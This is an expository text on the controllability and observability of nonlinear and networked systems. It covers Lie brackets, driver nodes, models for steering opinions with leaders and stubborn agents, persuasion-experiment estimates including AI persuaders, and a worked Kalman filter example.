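Without input, x can rest at −1, 0 or 1. It returns to −1 or 1 after a small disturbance but moves away from 0. To linearize, we replace the right-hand side with a linear approximation at the chosen point. A holds the slopes with respect to the state variables and B the slopes with respect to the inputs, so here A = 1 − 3x² and B = 1. Near −1, the linear model is z' = −2z + u, where z = x + 1. K is the number 1 at every value of x, so it always has full rank.

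*Time-iteration methods for controllability* (Marbach, 2026) proves that a nonlinear system can be controlled near a resting point if its linearization there is controllable. For any deadline and any cap on the size of the input, however small, there is a neighbourhood of the resting point within which inputs below the cap can bring the system from any state to any other by the deadline. This works because small changes in the input can move the linear model's end state in every direction, and the true end state moves in almost the same way if the changes are small enough.

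The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood, and it applies only at states where the system can rest. It also requires the model's equations to have slopes. In opinion models where people ignore anyone whose views are too distant, there is no slope at the distance where they stop listening. Finally, the theorem covers only systems that pass the linear test, so a failed test proves nothing about the nonlinear system.

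### Passing every local test without being able to cross

Suppose u must stay between −0.2 and 0.2, and the goal is to move x from near −1 to near 1. On the way, x has to pass −0.577, where the system's own dynamics pull it back at a rate of 0.385, more than any permitted input can overcome. With u held at its maximum of 0.2, x rises to −0.88 and stops.

These inputs can hold x between −1.09 and −0.88, between −0.21 and 0.21, or between 0.88 and 1.09. Marbach's theorem guarantees local control inside each range, but no permitted input can move x from the lowest range to the next.

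The linear model near −1 is quite accurate until it suddenly isn't:

| Constant input u | Where the linear model settles | Where x settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| 0.2 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | −0.79 |
| 0.4 | −0.80 | 1.16 |

The linear model also makes crossing look harder than it is. It implies that reaching 1 takes a permanent input of 4, but an input of 0.5 brings x from −1 to 0 in about 5 units of time. The input can stop shortly afterwards, because x then goes to 1 by itself and stays there.

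This is the simplest model of a tipping point. If u rises slowly from zero, x changes little until u passes 0.385, when the lower resting point disappears and x moves to the upper one. x stays there when u returns to zero, and moves back only if u falls below −0.385.

Institutional lock-in may work in a similar way. In a town where nearly everyone pays in cash, shops have little reason to accept phone payments because few customers ask, and customers don't ask because few shops accept them. A small subsidy for card readers might have a small effect that disappears when the subsidy ends, while a larger one could change the town's habits permanently. The equation only illustrates this pattern, and its 0.385 is not an estimate for any institution. Measuring a real barrier would be difficult because data from a town that has always used cash only cover behavior near the lower resting point. An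 economist could use them to estimate the slope there, which is −2 in the equation, but not the shape of the curve further up.

### Steering around a failed test

The opposite mistake is to give up on a system because its linearization fails. Liu and Barabási use an example that Brockett introduced:

x1' = u1

x2' = u2

x3' = x1u2 − x2u1

At zero, the slopes of the third line are all zero. The linear model is therefore x3' = 0, K has rank 2 instead of 3, and x3 appears to be out of reach. Now apply the two inputs in turn, each for one unit of time, first forwards and then backwards:

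| Step | u1 | u2 | (x1, x2, x3) after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | (0, 1, 2) |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | (0, 0, 2) |

Each input sums to zero over the sequence, and x1 and x2 return to their starting values, but x3 rises by 2. Starting with u2 instead lowers x3 by 2.

The Lie bracket predicts this movement. Write g1 for the rates of change that one unit of u1 produces, here (1, 0, −x2), and g2 for those that one unit of u2 produces, here (0, 1, x1). The bracket is

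[g1, g2] = (Dg2)g1 − (Dg1)g2

where D stands for the table of slopes. The first term is the change in the second input's effect as the first input moves the state, and the second term is the reverse. Here u1 raises x1, which raises the effect of u2 on x3 at a rate of 1. Meanwhile u2 raises x2, which changes the effect of u1 on x3 at a rate of −1. The bracket is therefore (0, 0, 1 − (−1)) = (0, 0, 2), exactly the movement in the table.

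In general, four steps of length τ move the state by about τ² times the bracket, so a small movement in that direction requires much larger steps. For example, raising x3 by 0.0002 takes steps that move x1 and x2 by 0.01, fifty times as far.

Drivers combine steering and driving to move a car sideways into a parking space. Liu and Barabási describe a car by its position (two numbers), its heading and the angle of its front wheels, with steering and driving as inputs. When the car points straight ahead, the linear model implies that it can never move sideways or turn. But the Lie bracket of steering and driving gives a third motion, the wriggle used to get out of a tight space, and the bracket of wriggling and driving gives a fourth, a sideways slide. Steering, driving, wriggling and sliding together span all four dimensions wherever the car is.

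This is the Lie algebra rank condition, which requires the directions that come from the model's equations, from their brackets, and from brackets of those brackets to span all n dimensions. A system without drift stands still when all its inputs are zero. Wei-Liang Chow and Petr Rashevskii proved independently in the late 1930s that such a system can go from any state to any other if the condition holds everywhere in a connected state space and inputs can push both ways.

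### Why drift weakens the guarantee

Societies do not stand still when policy stops. The general model is

x' = f(x) + g1(x)u1 + g2(x)u2 + …

where f is the drift. The rank condition now includes brackets with f, but a policymaker can reverse an input and cannot reverse the drift. What the condition guarantees is accessibility: the states that inputs can reach fill a solid region instead of a line or a surface. The starting point may lie on the edge of that region, with no way back.

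For example, let d be the gap between a tax rate and the rate the government promised, and let D be the public's distrust. The government controls how fast the gap changes, so d' = u, and any gap increases distrust, so D' = d². With the state written as (d, D), the input direction is g = (1, 0) and the drift is f = (0, d²). The bracket [g, f] is (0, 2d), and [g, [g, f]] is (0, 2). This last vector and g span both dimensions, so the rank condition holds everywhere, even though D can never fall.

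If D' were d³ instead, taxes below the promised rate would reduce distrust. Marbach proves that this version is locally controllable. The government can add a temporary detour to its path for d and scale it by a factor μ. The final level of D is then a cubic polynomial in μ, which takes every real value. Both versions have the same linearization at zero, d' = u and D' = 0, so no test on that linearization could distinguish them.

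In 1987 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann gave a condition that explains the difference. A bracket is "bad" if it contains the drift an odd number of times and every input an even number of times, because reversing all the inputs then leaves its direction unchanged. Other brackets are "good". With d², the direction (0, 2) comes from a bracket that contains the drift once and the input twice, so the bracket is bad. With d³, the bracket that gives the needed direction contains the input three times, so it is good. Roughly, Sussmann proved that a system that meets the rank condition is locally controllable if good brackets with fewer terms can offset every bad one.

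According to *On the Local Controllability of a Class of Quadratic Systems* (2024), the rank condition is still necessary for local controllability at a resting point when the equations can be written as power series. But *Convergent realizations of Lie subalgebras* (2026) describes the general case with drift as an open problem, with complete conditions known only for particular classes of systems. Controllability may also be hard to check even where an answer exists. Liu and Barabási cite a 1988 result that checking controllability is NP-hard for some nonlinear systems whose accessibility a computer can check quickly.

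Limits on inputs can also affect controllability. *On the controllability of nonlinear systems with a periodic drift* (2024) includes a system that always meets certain bracket conditions but whose controllability depends on the shape of the set of permitted inputs. This matters for policy because many instruments work in only one direction. For example, a regulator can fine a company for polluting but may have no power to pay it to stop.

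### Inferring the state of a nonlinear system

Robert Hermann and Arthur Krener published the counterpart for observability in 1977. Two states are indistinguishable if they produce the same measurements under every permitted input. The test uses a table of slopes with respect to the state variables, covering each measurement and its successive rates of change under the permitted inputs. If the table has rank n at a given state, the measurements distinguish that state from all nearby states. For a linear system, the table reduces to the observability matrix O.

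The restriction to nearby states is important. An index that reports the square of an imbalance gives different values for 3 and 3.1, but the same value for 3 and −3 because both squares are 9.

In a nonlinear system, unlike a linear one, the choice of input can affect what can be learned from the data. Suppose enrolment in a scheme changes at the rate ru, where u is the subsidy and r is people's unknown responsiveness. Enrolment figures contain no information about r if the subsidy is zero, but r can be calculated from them if it is not. A government may therefore have to introduce a subsidy to find out how people respond to it.

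Some ambiguities remain whatever the input. One of Liu and Barabási's examples has the same form as a benefit scheme in which the data show only the total paid out so far. The total rises at the rate Na, where N is the number of claimants and a is the average claim, and N grows at an unknown constant rate. An analyst can work out Na and the growth rate from this record, but not N or a separately, because twice as many claimants with half the average claim would produce the same record. Separating them requires a count of the claimants.

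Liu and Barabási also describe a quick check that uses only a list of which variables appear in which equations to find the smallest number of measurements that could be enough. For the benefit scheme, it gives one measurement, the total, which is too few. They say such symmetries are extremely rare in large nonlinear systems. That is less reassuring for economic statistics, where many published totals are a quantity multiplied by a price.

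### Can one driver node control any nonlinear network?

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2011), in *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics*, proposed extending linearization beyond a single point by steering a network through a series of nearby states, with a new linear model at each. Every node's nonlinear response gives it an effect on itself, which usually differs from node to node. When these effects differ, one input is enough under the linear driver-node theory. They concluded that a single driver node can fully control any network with two-way links and one variable per node, and that nonlinear networks are easier to control than linear ones.

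A reply came within weeks. Sun, Cornelius and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"*, gave a counterexample with only two nodes. With one choice of coefficients, the node without an input obeys

x2' = 0.5x1² + 0.5x2²

Neither term can be negative, so no input can make x2 fall. Yet the linearization passes the rank test wherever x1 is nonzero.

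The error appears at (1, 1), where x2 is rising at a rate of 1. Wang and colleagues' linear model leaves this motion out because it keeps only the slopes. Adding it back does not fix the method. With x2 still at 1, the corrected linear model predicts that x2 changes at a rate equal to x1, so x1 must be negative for x2 to fall. But at x1 = −1, the true rate is +1, not the predicted −1. To get the desired effect, the input has to push the system out of the region where the linear model is accurate. Sun and colleagues prove that this is usually the case away from resting points when some variable has no input of its own.

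The counterexample settles the dispute over the general claim, but not over every network. Sun and colleagues agree that nonlinearity can help, but for different reasons. In one of their examples, a single input controls a hub, which drives two followers. One follower changes at a rate proportional to the hub's value, and the other at a rate proportional to the cube of that value. The system fails the linear test, but the input can steer all three variables because the followers respond to the hub along differently shaped curves.

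Their other reason is that holding a network at a state where it would not rest by itself generally requires direct control of every node. A nonlinear network may have several stable resting states, whereas a linear one normally has at most one. If the desired state is one of these, it can be enough to push the network into the region from which it moves there unaided, as with the temporary input of 0.5 in the tipping example. Three of the four critics had already published a method for finding such pushes when there are limits on what one can change.

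A controller can also change the links. In *Tempological Control of Network Dynamics*, Zhang and Cornelius (2025) simulate oscillators that should move in step, connected by networks in which some links push them apart. None of the networks can keep them in step on its own, but a controller that keeps switching to whichever network brings them closest to the goal usually succeeds if it has enough networks to choose from. A given set of networks tends to work from almost every starting point or from almost none. The method needs up-to-date information on every oscillator, and a similar requirement would be hard to meet for a government that wanted to change who deals with whom.

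### A structural test for group interactions

Lin's structural test covers influences that add together. Pickard and colleagues extended it in 2026 to polynomial models, in which several variables can act jointly through a product such as x1x2x3. For example, three committees may all have to agree before a department changes policy.

The two conditions resemble those for linear systems. First, the inputs must be able to reach every variable, but a joint influence carries their effect onward only after they have reached all its sources. Second, every group of variables must have at least as many distinct incoming influences as it has members, counting a joint influence once however many sources it has. If both hold, the system is controllable for almost all strengths of influence, again assuming no limit on the inputs.

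The reachability condition can add many driver nodes. In random networks with 20 variables and 20 interactions, each involving six variables, matching alone gave an average of 2.8 driver nodes, but an exhaustive search showed that an average of 8.8 were needed.

The full result applies only to polynomials of odd degree. Reversing the sign of every variable reverses an odd-degree effect such as x1x2x3 but not an even-degree one such as x². The distrust example had the same difficulty. For even degree, the two conditions guarantee only accessibility. If a model mixes degrees and the highest is odd, the analyst can apply the test to the highest-degree terms alone.

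This excludes many familiar social models. In the standard epidemic model, for example, new infections are proportional to the product of two variables, the number of infected people and the number who can still catch the disease. A system that falls outside the test may still be controllable, however. If x3' = x1x2 and there are separate inputs for x1 and x2, a controller can lower x3 by giving x1 and x2 opposite signs.

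### Plants, pollinators and yeast genes

A linear model might still show which nodes matter most in a nonlinear network, even if it cannot prove that the network is controllable. *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (Jiang and Lai, 2019) tested this. Ying-Cheng Lai also co-wrote the 2011 paper that claimed one driver node was enough.

Jiang and Lai used field data on which animals pollinate which plants to simulate the populations with a standard nonlinear model. In this model each species benefits from its partners, but with diminishing returns. When the benefits become too weak, all species collapse together, and restoring the benefits does not bring them back. Jiang and Lai then held one pollinator species at a fixed abundance, as a conservation programme might, and raised the benefits from zero until the whole network recovered. They repeated this for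 every pollinator, and counted a species as more important if the network recovered at a lower level of benefit.

The linear ranking came from treating the same map as a linear network, computing 1,000 of its smallest possible sets of driver nodes, and counting how often each species appeared in them. A network usually has a great many such sets, and one had about a trillion, all the same size.

Species with many partners tended to be best at restoring the nonlinear network but were mostly absent from the smallest driver sets. Jiang and Lai ranked species in 43 networks by how well they restored the network and by how often they appeared in these sets, and found a negative correlation between the two rankings in most networks. A few had small positive correlations, and only one had a large one. That network had six pollinators, and every smallest driver set included four of them, though not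 necessarily the same four.

Results were similar for a network of yeast genes that regulate each other. In one part of that network, holding certain genes at a high level of activity could not restore the rest at all, although those genes appeared in more than 80 percent of the smallest driver sets.

The title claims somewhat more than this evidence supports. One ranking shows which single species can revive a collapsed network, while the other shows which species need an input to bring every population to any chosen level. Some of the disagreement probably comes from this difference in goals rather than from nonlinearity. In Pickard and colleagues' simulations, the driver nodes of nonlinear networks with a few large hubs also tended to be poorly connected. The linear ranking is also fragile, because if each species had a different rate of decline, almost any of them could be the sole driver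 of a connected network, and the ranking would contain no information.

The study is still a good reason not to use driver-node counts to decide whom to support or protect. Its other findings may apply to social systems whose members depend on one another and can collapse together, such as shops and their customers or banks that lend to each other. Supporting a well-connected member might help these systems recover too. But the study used simulated populations with the same basic growth rates for every species. Unlike bees, bankers can also anticipate a rescue, and those who expect one may take more risks or lend to different partners, which would change the network used for the ranking.

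## Steering opinions in networks with leaders and stubborn people

Models of public opinion also describe networks in which some members matter more than others. Several of the best-known models are linear, so Kalman's tests apply to them directly. The state is the list of people's opinions, each a number from 0 to 1 that might measure how strongly someone supports a carbon tax. The input is what a campaign, an official or a company says to them. Time is again divided into periods.

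### Averaging and stubbornness

In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Each row of W lists the weights one person gives to everyone's opinions, including their own, and sums to 1. Suppose the first of two people gives 0.9 to their own opinion and 0.1 to the other's, while the second gives 0.7 to their own and 0.3 to the other's. If the first starts at 0 and the second at 1, they end up agreeing on 0.25, because the first gives less weight to the other's opinion and so has three times the influence.

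A DeGroot group whose members all influence one another, at least indirectly, normally reaches consensus. Real groups often don't. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen therefore let people stay attached to their initial opinions:

x(t+1) = SWx(t) + (I − S)x(0)

Here I is the identity matrix and S is a diagonal matrix of susceptibilities. A person with susceptibility 1 behaves as in DeGroot's model, one with 0 never moves, and one with 0.7 always gives a weight of 0.3 to the opinion they started with. Once opinions stop changing, x(t+1) equals x(t), and solving for it gives the final opinions:

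x* = (I − SW)⁻¹(I − S)x(0)

Opinions converge to this point if everyone is at least slightly stubborn and everyone influences everyone else at least indirectly, as Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intransigence or compromise*. Each final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones, so it stays within their range.

Stubbornness can give one person a lot of influence over a group. The same paper models a series of discussions, each followed by a vote, in which anyone too far from the median opinion refuses to move in the next round. In one example, five people give each other equal weight, and one starts with an opinion of 1 while the other four start at 0. If all five are slightly stubborn throughout, they eventually settle on their average, 0.2. Under the voting rule they settle on 0.71, because the lone dissenter doesn't start to compromise until the others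 have come close. Researchers have applied the underlying model of repeated discussions to the UN climate talks that led to the Paris Agreement.

### A leader as an input

A fully stubborn person influences the others and ignores them in return. If someone can choose what that person says, the person's stated opinion is an input, u, and the person is a leader in the language of these models. Put the weights that the followers give each other in A and the weights they give the leader in B. Then

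x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + d

where d is the constant pull of the followers' initial opinions and of any stubborn people whom nobody controls. Rastgoftar (2025), in *Steering Opinion through Dynamic Stackelberg Optimization*, uses this form, with u as the change in the stubborn people's opinions. If the leader keeps repeating the same opinion, the followers end at

x* = (I − A)⁻¹(Bu + d).

In *Containment Control Approach for Steering Opinion in a Social Network*, Rastgoftar (2025) shows that the followers' final opinions are weighted averages of the stubborn people's opinions and the followers' initial ones.

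Two followers each give weight 0.5 to their own current opinion and 0.2 to the other's. The first gives the remaining 0.3 to a leader whose opinion is always 1, and the second gives it to their own initial opinion, which is 0. Their opinions settle at 5/7 and 2/7, and further discussion doesn't bring them closer. If both give the 0.3 to the leader instead, both end at 1.

Tian and Wang (2016), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, point out that one can treat initial opinions as extra leaders who never move. Adding these leaders to the state makes the model fail the controllability test because no input can affect them, just as no input can affect the world oil price in a model that includes it.

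### What one leader can do with two followers

When both followers give the leader a weight of 0.3, B is (0.3, 0.3) and AB is (0.21, 0.21), so K has rank 1. As with the two identical regions under one central bank, the input cannot affect the difference between the followers' opinions. Here that difference shrinks to 0.3 times its size each period, so followers who start at 0.2 and 0.8 are about 0.05 apart after two periods.

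Now suppose that only the first follower hears the leader, and the second puts a weight of 0.2 on the first's opinion and 0.8 on its own. The rows of A are (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), B is (0.3, 0) and AB is (0.15, 0.06). The matrix [B AB] has rank 2, so formally the leader can bring the pair to any two opinions. If both start at 0.5 and the goal is (0.1, 0.9), the leader needs two periods and must state opinions of 7.2 and then −4.2, both of which fall outside the 0-to-1 opinion scale.

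If the leader's statements must stay between 0 and 1, the leader can't reach the goal in any number of periods. For the second follower to be at 0.9 now, the first must have been at 0.5 or higher one period ago, since the second can't have been above 1. The first therefore can't be below 0.45 now. The largest gap the leader can create with the second follower above the first is just under 0.4. To get close to that gap, the leader brings both followers nearly to 1, which takes dozens of periods, and then says 0 three times. This leaves the first follower at about 0.46 and the second at about 0.86.

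The rank test is therefore of very little use for this kind of model. Averaging never creates an opinion more extreme than the ones that go into it, so the followers stay within the range of their own opinions, the leader's statements and any fixed opinions that still influence them. Even inside that range, a leader who has to influence one follower through another can produce only some combinations of opinions.

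### Symmetry in larger networks

The two followers who both hear the leader are interchangeable, and the same thing happens in larger groups. Yazicioglu, Abbas and Egerstedt (2012), in *A Tight Lower Bound on the Controllability of Networks with Multiple Leaders*, study networks in which everyone moves towards their neighbours and the leaders also receive inputs. They give each leader a separate cell and sort the followers into cells so that everyone in a cell has the same number of neighbours in every other cell. With as few cells as possible, people in the same cell converge whatever the leaders do, and the rank of K cannot exceed the number of cells.

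They also show that with one leader, the rank is at least the number of different distances from the leader, counting the leader's own distance of zero.

Suppose a manager has two team heads, each with three staff. If the manager is the only leader, there are three cells (the manager, the heads and the staff) and three distances, so K has rank 3 in this network of nine people. The manager can influence the average of the heads and the average of the staff, but not any difference between the teams. If one head also gets an independent input, both limits rise to 5. The inputs can then steer the two teams differently, though differences within a team still fade on their own.

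Tran and Ahn (2022) note in *Further Analysis on Structure and Spectral Properties of Symmetric Graphs* that almost all large networks have no such symmetry. But societies are not random networks. Organization charts deliberately repeat the same pattern, and a broadcaster's audience contains many people who hear the same programme and have little else in common.

Near-symmetry is almost as restrictive as exact symmetry. If the second of the two interchangeable followers gives the leader's opinion a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.3, and its own a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.5, the rank rises to 2. But if the two start in agreement and all opinions stay between 0 and 1, the leader can never move them more than about 0.014 apart.

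### When people ignore distant opinions

Averaging models assume that people give a source the same weight however much they disagree with it. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause dropped this assumption in 2002. In their bounded confidence model, people average only over opinions within a distance R of their own. If four people start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and R is 0.3, the first two settle on 0.15 and the other two on 0.85, and the pairs never influence each other.

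A leader subject to the same limit on distance has to move gradually. Suppose a follower at 0.2 closes 30 percent of the gap to the leader each period, but only if the gap is below 0.3. Saying 1 from the start has no effect. If the leader instead stays 0.29 ahead until reaching 1, the top of the scale, and then remains there, the follower passes 0.9 in nine periods. Without the limit, saying 1 every time would take six. The linear tests can't detect this difficulty in advance, because in a linearization the leader is either within range and has influence or out of range and has none.

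*Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026), a review of models of opinion manipulation, describes how researchers treat steering opinions as an optimization problem. Leaders are penalized for being far from the target opinion and for being far from their followers' average. Weighting the first penalty heavily produces a radical strategy, and weighting the second heavily produces a populist one. The weights can change over time, so that leaders stay close to their followers at first and move them toward the target later.

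Delays make gradual steering harder. *On the control of the Hegselmann-Krause model with leadership and time delay* (Paolucci and Pignotti, 2021) proves that a leader can bring a whole group to any chosen opinion if news of what people think travels fast enough. The proof allows only a short delay. Suppose opinions range from −1 to 1 and the leader's pull closes gaps at a rate between 0.5 and 1 per unit of time, depending on distance. Even if the leader's influence declines with distance as gently as those rates permit, the condition for bringing the followers together with the leader allows a delay of only about 0.025 units. Longer delays may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The more important assumption is that followers listen to the leader at every distance, even though they ignore each other when they disagree too much. This removes most of the difficulty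 that bounded confidence creates, and it seems doubtful for a politician whom half the public distrusts.

### Steering people whose susceptibility is unknown

All these calculations take B as given, but a campaign rarely knows how strongly each person will respond. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates these responses while it steers opinions. In each period, a planner spends some effort u on each person. This moves the person's opinion a fraction hu of the way to the target, where h is the person's unknown susceptibility to the planner. People then average their opinions with their neighbours' opinions.

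The algorithm predicts the next opinions, compares them with the actual ones and corrects its estimates of h. This works only while people are away from the target, because someone who already holds the target opinion does not move, whatever their susceptibility. The algorithm therefore alternates between keeping everyone at least a minimum distance from the target while it learns, and using its estimates to move them closer. The minimum distance shrinks with each cycle, and the learning stops once the estimates are good enough.

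Paul and colleagues prove that opinions converge to the target, and they calculate how much closer a given budget can bring them. If the planner moves everyone at the same rate, the largest distance from the target shrinks to at most e^(−C/S) of its original size, where C is total spending and S is the sum of 1/h over all people. For two people with h = 0.5, cutting the distance to a tenth takes a budget of 9.2. If one of them has h = 0.1 instead, it takes 27.6, so a few unresponsive people can account for most of the cost.

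The planner can succeed without estimates of h, which only speed up the process. Any effort that moves everyone part of the way to the target each period is enough, because the model makes the planner's task easier in other ways. The planner can reach each person separately, knows the network and sees everyone's current opinion, and the target is the same for all. Most importantly, although the averaging weights come from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each period starts from the latest opinions and nothing pulls people back to their initial ones. If people stayed attached to their initial opinions, they could drift away from the target once the planner stopped. Paul and colleagues tested the method only in simulations.

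### Pushing people, lying to them or changing whom they hear

The review by Estrada and colleagues compares places where a manipulator can intervene. Pushing each person separately is the most powerful option. In their continuous-time version of the Hegselmann-Krause model, such pushes can bring any group to any target opinion from any starting point. Control through leaders is weaker, because every leader gets the same push and the followers get none directly.

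A liar inside the group can show each person a different opinion, always close enough to that person's own that they will listen. In simulations, a liar who faces only a small penalty for lying brings everyone to the liar's own view. When there are several liars, one who faces a large penalty does better if another with a different goal faces a small one, because the second liar moves people's opinions close enough for the first to influence them.

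A platform may prefer to change who hears whom rather than change opinions directly. This is the weakest method in the comparison but perhaps the most realistic, since it resembles adjusting what appears in a social media feed. Suppose four people hold the opinions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. By choosing their contacts, the platform may be able to bring them all to 0.6 but can never bring them to 0.8, because people only move towards opinions that someone already holds. It must also keep at least one person at or above 0.6 throughout, because once everyone is below 0.6, the group can no longer reach it. If the initial opinions have a gap too wide for people on either side to listen to each other, no choice of contacts produces consensus.

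The review also covers a model of rival campaigns in which people hold one of two opinions and adopt those of randomly chosen contacts. If a campaign with a fixed budget knows whom its rival is targeting, its best response is roughly to target the same people. This works best when the rival has concentrated its effort on a few people. The campaign can refine this strategy by also targeting their neighbours, which limits how far the rival's influence spreads.

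### What group discussions can test

Friedkin and Johnsen tested their model on small groups whose members stated an opinion before and after a discussion and reported how much weight they gave each other's opinions. According to Tian and Wang, the evidence indicates that groups usually fail to agree because members are stubborn, not because they have talked too little. This favours the Friedkin-Johnsen model over DeGroot's, in which enough talking would normally end any disagreement.

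A close fit to a single discussion is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. If a person's final opinion lies between their initial opinion and the weighted average of the group's final opinions, some susceptibility between 0 and 1 reproduces it exactly, so estimating susceptibilities from the same discussion almost guarantees a good fit. Stronger tests are to use susceptibilities from one discussion to predict the next, or to check whether people ever end up outside the group's initial range, which the model rules out.

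### How strong is the input?

The entries of B matter most for steering, and recent experiments on persuasion give some idea of their size. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or an AI system, then asked them to rate it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

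| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second study, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI lost its remaining advantage when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly.

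If a listener starts at 50 and the persuader argues for 100, a change of 13 points means the listener gives the persuader a weight of 0.26. For a random member of the public, the weight would be 0.09. The two followers gave their leader a weight of 0.3, which is about what an AI can achieve in one conversation and is therefore high for an ordinary campaign message.

The results also bear on bounded confidence. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Disagreement evidently does not stop people from listening in a conversation they have agreed to join, though it may well stop them when they can scroll past.

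The effects extend to behaviour. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour.

The changes in the table come from conversations that lasted about 15 minutes. A campaign that only adds an occasional argument to other conversations may have far less effect. Suppose that eight weeks of such messages moved opinions by 1 point in total.

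For a listener who starts at 50, that would mean a weight of about 0.02 for the whole eight weeks. Eight weekly conversations with the AI, each with a weight of 0.26, would bring the same listener to within 5 points of the persuader's position if nothing pulled them back in between. On these assumed numbers, a modeller who took B from the conversations and applied it to weekly background messages would overestimate the campaign's effect by a factor of about 45.

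The conversation experiments also don't measure A. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for people's opinions again right after the conversation, and the models differ greatly on what happens next. In DeGroot's model, a person who then talks to nobody keeps the 13-point shift forever. In Friedkin and Johnsen's, a person who gives a weight of 0.3 to their original opinion and the rest to their current one loses 30 percent of the remaining shift each period and has less than half a point left after ten. To hold opinion at the new level, the persuader would have to keep talking to the same people, competing with their friends and with rival persuaders who have similar tools.

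## Estimating hidden conditions from data with the Kalman filter

A persuader who wants to hold opinion at a new level first has to know its current level, which polls measure only roughly. Economic policymakers have the same difficulty. Surveys miss people, statistics appear weeks after the events they describe, and nobody measures the output gap directly. Proietti and Luati (2012), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of time series models*, list other hidden quantities that economists try to estimate, such as core inflation and the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady.

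The observability test shows whether exact data would reveal hidden conditions. The Kalman filter estimates them from inexact data and calculates how large the errors in its estimates are likely to be. Kalman published the filter in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960). UNC, which hosts a transcription of the paper, attributes the filter's wide use largely to advances in digital computing.

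### Predict, compare, weight, update

The filter adds two kinds of error to the linear model:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t)

Here w stands for the shocks that move the state and v for measurement error. Both average zero and cannot be predicted from their own past values. Their variances, or average squared sizes, are Q and R. With several variables, Q and R are matrices, with Q also showing how the shocks move together and R how the measurement errors move together.

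From one period to the next, the filter keeps only an estimate of the state, x̂, and the variance of its error, P. A superscript minus marks values predicted before the new reading arrives, and a superscript T marks a transposed matrix.

| Step | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | x̂⁻ = Ax̂ + Bu and P⁻ = APAᵀ + Q | Run the model forward one period. New shocks add to the uncertainty. |
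| Compare | e = y − Cx̂⁻ and S = CP⁻Cᵀ + R | e is the surprise, the part of the reading that the model did not predict. S is its variance. |
| Weight | L = P⁻CᵀS⁻¹ | The gain L sets how far the surprise moves the estimate. |
| Update | x̂ = x̂⁻ + Le and P = P⁻ − LCP⁻ | Correct the estimate and reduce its variance. |

*New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory* (Kalman and Bucy, 1961) describes the continuous-time version as a feedback system. The filter runs a copy of the model alongside the real process and corrects the copy using the difference between its output and the data. If the errors are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), no other method has a smaller average squared error. Otherwise, the filter is still the best by this measure among methods that combine the readings linearly.

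### One month of unemployment data

Suppose an analyst estimates unemployment at 5.0 percent with a variance of 0.04, so the typical error is the square root, 0.2 points. Unemployment changes from month to month with a variance of 0.01 and no tendency to rise or fall. A survey with an error variance of 0.09 then gives 5.6 percent.

The prediction stays at 5.0, but its variance rises to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The surprise is 0.6. The gain is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09) = 0.357, so the new estimate is 5.0 + 0.357 × 0.6 = 5.21. Its variance is (1 − 0.357) × 0.05 = 0.032, which is lower than before the survey and much lower than the survey's 0.09.

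The variance calculation does not use the reading of 5.6, so an analyst can work out in advance how accurate the estimates will become. With a survey every month, the estimate's variance settles at about 0.025 and the gain at 0.28. Halving the survey's error variance would lower the estimate's variance only to 0.017, because unemployment keeps changing between surveys.

An analyst who starts with no idea of the unemployment rate can give the first prediction an infinite variance. The first gain is then 1, so the first estimate equals the first reading, with a variance of 0.09.

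The filter needs values for A, C, Q and R. Proietti and Luati explain how to use the surprises to estimate any that are unknown. For a single statistic, each period gets a score of ln S + e²/S, and the analyst chooses the values that give the lowest total. If S is too small, e²/S is large even for ordinary surprises, and if S is too large, ln S rises. In the example, a typical surprise is 0.37, so one of 0.6 is not unusual. But surprises with the same sign month after month would be evidence against the model, since they are supposed to be unpredictable.

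### Updating a variable without measuring it

The filter can also correct estimates of variables that no statistic measures. In the toy economy, with the interest rate at neutral and no new shocks, the analyst knows that inflation was exactly 2 last period and estimates that period's output gap at 0 with a variance of 1. The model predicts inflation of 1.8 this period. If last period's gap was above 0, this period's gap and inflation will both be higher than predicted. The filter records this link as a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in P⁻.

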